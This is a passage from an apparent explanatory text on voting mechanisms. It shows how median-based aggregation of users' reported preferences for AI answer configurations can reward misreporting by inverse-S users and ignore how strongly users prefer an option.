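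Most importantly, all users must belong to the same one-parameter family, and inverse-S users don't. Suppose the developer adds configuration H, which gives a misleading answer 15% of the time, no answer 40%, a partly useful answer 25% and a complete answer 20%. Users in the family choose A when θ is below −0.318, H when θ is above about 0.217, and B in between. Inverse-S users value H at 0.511, A at 0.500 and B at 0.483, so they rank B, the middle option, last.

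If the other two users report −0.5 and 0, and an inverse-S user reports a high θ to support H, the median is 0 and the inverse-S user gets B. They can get A instead by posing as a cautious user. The developer could return to a majority vote between just two configurations, where nobody gains from lying, but would then have to choose which two to offer.

The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If the true values are −1, −0.3 and −0.3, the median user narrowly prefers B, so the company chooses it. The first user loses 0.0143 by getting B instead of A, while each of the others gains only 0.0004. The company would have chosen A by averaging honest reports, but it can't expect honest reports if it averages them.
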